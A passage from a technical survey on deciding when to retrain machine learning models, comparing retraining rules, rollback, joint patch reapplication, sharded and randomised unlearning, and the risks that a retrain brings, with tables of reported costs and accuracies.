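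*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) tested all three versions on seven datasets over a range of retraining costs. The fixed interval was the most expensive on six datasets and the cheapest on the seventh, a collection of wildlife photographs. The threshold and cumulative versions were always within 2% of each other in cost.

Regol and colleagues' own rule learns from a handful of earlier models to forecast the accuracy of both the current model and models not yet trained. The forecast includes its uncertainty, and the rule is to retrain if the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost is lower with retraining than without. This rule had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. The table shows results for one of them, where the task is to predict whether electricity prices will rise or fall. A cost of 1 means getting every prediction in one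 period wrong.

| Rule | Retrains at a price of 0.1 | Total cost | Retrains at a price of 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rule | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Change detector (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The change detector only tests whether the data have changed, so it retrains equally often at both prices. This makes it reasonable when retraining is cheap but a poor choice when it is expensive. Small differences in the table may not reflect real differences between methods. At the higher price, neither CARA's threshold version nor the schedule with perfect foresight ever retrained, yet their costs differ by 0.10, probably because the trials used different stretches of data.

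Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrains worth doing over T periods:

T − √(α/L)

Let α be the penalty for a retrain, and L the largest change in error rate that one more period of training data can cause. Over ten periods, no retrain is worthwhile if α is more than 81L.

Alarms did worse in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), which reports 3,933 simulation runs in which each rule could retrain the model up to 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows percent accuracy after the change, on simulated data, for a model that stays frozen between retrains.

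| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Alarm on the error rate | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Change detector (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The alarms did worse mainly because they used their retraining budget badly. The alarm on the error rate used 66 to 77% of its budget before the change, in response to chance fluctuations. The change detector triggered too little retraining when the change was gradual, using only 30% of its budget. The alarms did better under recurring change, but their lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

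When a retrain took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, the system skipped every other one and so lost half of its allowed retrains. But slow retraining raised the error alarm's accuracy from 49% to 72% after a sudden change, because the alarm couldn't trigger another retrain while one was running and so still had retrains left when the change came.

When the model also learned a little from every new example, never retraining did about as well as any retraining rule. In the drift recursion, each new example corrects some inherited error, so ρ is below 1 and there is little left for retraining to correct. Dasari tested this only on a linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction.

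Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, reports the opposite result for alarms, also from a simulation. A second "shadow" model learns from every new observation, while the deployed model stays fixed. The alarm measures the divergence between the two models, minus the amount normal for a deployed model of that age. Its total cost was lower than that of a tuned fixed interval in all 72 scenarios, by 32% on average. It also beat CUSUM, an alarm on the running total of score differences, in 58 scenarios, but by only 2.5% on average. When the cost of retraining was very low, it beat the fixed interval in 48 scenarios and CUSUM in 26.

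Two differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. First, Katz penalized each retrain instead of capping the number, so an early false alarm did not prevent a later retrain. Second, a shadow model gives a clearer signal than a noisy error rate. For a patched model, however, the exact counterpart of the shadow model is a clean retrain, which the developer is trying to avoid. The joint patch is a substitute that takes less compute, but comparing the deployed model with it reveals only the drift caused by stacking patches.

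### Cheaper steps than a full retrain

A developer who decides that drift is too large still has several options short of a full retrain.

| Step | Main cost | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Loading saved weights | All error since the checkpoint | Older errors, and the faults that later patches had fixed |
| Joint reapplication | One optimisation over all patches | Error from stacking | The joint patch's own distance from a clean retrain |
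| New post-training | All fine-tuning, but no pretraining | Error from edits and fine-tunes | Faults from pretraining |
| Retraining one shard | Training on part of the data | All influence of the deleted data | Lower accuracy from splitting the data |
| Correction outside the weights | A small extra cost for every query | The unwanted answers | The fault in the weights |

Rollback is the cheapest of these. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) assumes for its simulations that a rollback costs a fifth as much as a retrain, but does not measure this. Storing old versions takes modest space, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a hundred versions take up 1.6 terabytes. The main drawback is that rollback removes every later fix, as happened when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Rollback alone is unacceptable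 for deletions because it restores the deleted data's influence.

Joint reapplication avoids this loss by applying one patch, covering all corrections so far, to a clean checkpoint. This requires a record of every patch and, for deletions, the original weights and some of the deleted data, which the developer may not be allowed to keep. There is good evidence that joint reapplication helps. It kept 10,000 factual edits working where ordinary stacking failed, and it greatly reduced the damage from successive deletions in language models and image generators.

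A developer can combine joint reapplication with occasional retrains. Suppose each patch adds one unit of harm, 0.9 from stacking and 0.1 from the approximation, which remains even in a joint patch. If a joint reapplication costs 200 and a retrain 5,000, the interval formula gives a reapplication every √(2·200/0.9) = 21 patches and a retrain every √(2·5,000/0.1) = 316. The average cost per patch is then about 51, compared with 100 for retrains alone. These numbers are only illustrative, because the split between the two sources of harm is unknown for large models and a reapplication costs more as the list of patches grows.

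Repeating only the post-training is a natural choice for corrective fine-tunes. A clean retrain would use the same pretraining data, so this gives the same result, apart from the random seed, without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. This also works for deletions if the deleted data appeared only in fine-tuning. It works less well for factual edits, because the pretrained model learned the old facts.

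### Retraining part of a model

A developer who expects deletion requests can organise training so that each request affects only a small part of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called SISA. It splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model for that example's shard. The developer also adds each shard's data in slices during training and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save made before the deleted example was added.

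The deleted example has no influence on the result, so no error carries over to the next deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each:

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

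For the last figure, an answer is correct if the right label is among the model's top five. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points, but SISA can't delete anything from that earlier training.

The speed-up from sharding shrinks as requests reach more shards. If 8 requests fall at random on 20 shards, about 34% of the shards need retraining, and with 39 requests about 86% do. With three requests per shard, 95% do. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only below about three requests per shard. More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data.

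Slicing alone could also reduce how much of a language model's pretraining must be repeated after a deletion, if the developer goes through the text once in a fixed order and saves the weights often. To delete a document, the developer would restart from the last weights saved before it. For one document at a random position, this takes half a pretraining run on average. The earliest of nine such documents is, on average, a tenth of the way through, so deleting all nine together takes 90% of a run. The time saved therefore soon disappears as the number of documents grows, unless the developer places the data most likely to be deleted near the end.

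### Corrections outside the weights

Some corrections leave the model's weights unchanged. Arif and colleagues train a prefix that adds only 0.003% to the parameters of Llama 2, or about 200,000 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The prefix is trained to make the model behave like a safer reference model, so the method requires having one. They report improvements in toxicity, bias and refusals comparable to those of stronger safety-trained models.

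*ICCU* keeps written refusal rules in a separate store. It compares each query with short numerical summaries of the forbidden topics. If the query is close to one, the language model uses the relevant rules to determine whether to refuse. It can do this in a separate call before answering or in the same call, which takes less compute. Either way, the method adds computation to every query, not just once per patch.

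Because the fault stays in the weights, anyone who has them can run the model without the prefix or the rules. This approach is therefore better suited to models the developer hosts than to models whose weights are public. It also doesn't satisfy a requirement to erase data from the model itself.

### What repeated deletions cost

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the resources needed for repeated unlearning and repeated retraining in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*. They removed images in eight requests of 1,000 each from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their method, SALA, estimates the range of scores a model would give each image if it had never trained on it, then moves each deleted image's score into that range.

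| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Eight requests (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after each request | 0 | 9,854 | 9,854 |
| SALA with quick estimates | 50 | 411 | 461 |
| SALA with full estimates | 46,212 | 1,503 | 47,715 |

The quick version was 21 times faster than retraining. It takes its estimates from checkpoints of the original training run, which the developer has to organise in a special way from the start. The full version trains dozens of extra models to get better estimates. At these rates, it would take less total computing time than repeated retraining only after about 45 requests. The totals exclude the initial training.

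Part of the saving comes from accepting some drift. Xiao and colleagues measured how much the scores for deleted and retained images differed from those of retrained models, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The quick version scored 0.35 after the first request and 0.29 after the eighth, so by this measure the errors didn't build up. But its accuracy on the deleted images was 0.1 points above the retrained model's after the first request and 2.6 points above it after the eighth. Eight requests are too few to tell whether that gap would keep growing.

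### Retraining at random

Randomised methods can avoid most retrains without any drift. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) uses the fact that training with added noise can produce the same model with or without a particular example.

Suppose training on all the data produces model A or model B with 50% probability each. Without one person's record, the probabilities would be 49% for A and 51% for B. When that person asks for deletion, a developer who has model B keeps it, and a developer who has model A keeps it with 98% probability and otherwise switches to B. The probability of ending with A is then 0.5 × 0.98, or 49%, the same as after retraining without the record. The model changes in only 1% of cases, which is also the difference between the two distributions.

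Let s be the largest such difference that deleting any one example can cause. This stability constant is a property of the training algorithm. Over k requests, the expected number of retrains is about

s·k

With s = 0.01, a thousand requests lead to about ten retrains. After each deletion, the model has exactly the same distribution as a clean retrain, so no error carries over to the next deletion. The real algorithm applies the same kind of test to the noisy results of intermediate training steps, so it has to store those results. For the models that Ullah and Arora study, the expected computation per request is about s times that of a retrain, ignoring logarithmic factors.

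A small s requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. For smooth convex losses with n examples and d weights, the loss on new data exceeds the best possible by roughly

1/√n + √d/(n·s)

The first term comes from limited data and the second from the noise. With a million examples, 10,000 weights and s = 0.1, both terms are 0.001. Lowering s to 0.01 makes retrains ten times rarer but raises the second term to 0.01. These accuracy guarantees cover only convex problems, so they don't extend to large language models.

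### When only a retrain will do

A full retrain is unavoidable when every usable checkpoint contains the fault and suppressing it is not enough. This mostly happens when the fault comes from pretraining data. For example, if a court orders a developer to completely remove the influence of certain documents, rolling back to the pretrained model doesn't help, because that model has already learned from them. Unlearning may hide what the model learned, but brief further training or compression can bring it back. A false pattern that runs through much of the training text may also affect far more answers than any set of patches can cover.

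The other clear case for retraining is when a model has used up its certified error budget, so its guarantee no longer holds. Only a retrain can start a new budget, no matter how close the model still is to a clean retrain. A covariance reset does not restore the budget, because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

In both cases, the developer has to correct the data before retraining, or the new model may pick up the same fault, as with OpenAI's goblins.

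### What a retrain can break

Retraining removes accumulated error but also discards properties of the old model that nobody recorded. An edit or corrective fine-tune carries over only if the developer has turned it into training data. Learned prefixes may stop working because they were fitted to the old weights. The random seed changes too, so jailbreaks that failed on the old model may work on the new one, even if both have the same average score.

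New training data can also be worse than the old. Sadeghian and colleagues study systems that retrain when their error rate rises. If a broken data feed caused the rise, retraining fits the model to corrupted data. Their system therefore puts each retrained model through a two-stage trial before it replaces the old one, and rolls back if the trial fails.

Such trials had mixed results. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system with six others on 13 data streams. When retraining carried a high penalty, their system beat retraining at fixed intervals, retraining with a change detector, and never retraining on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. When the penalty for a retrain was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial and rollback improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream with corrupted data, the rollbacks happened as intended,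 but simpler retraining rules did better.

Retraining a large language model costs far more than one wrong answer, so a trial is easier to justify. The interval formula should also include the damage that retraining might cause. If a retrained model has a 10% chance of a new fault that costs 10,000, C rises from 5,000 to 6,000, and the best interval rises from 100 patches to about 110.
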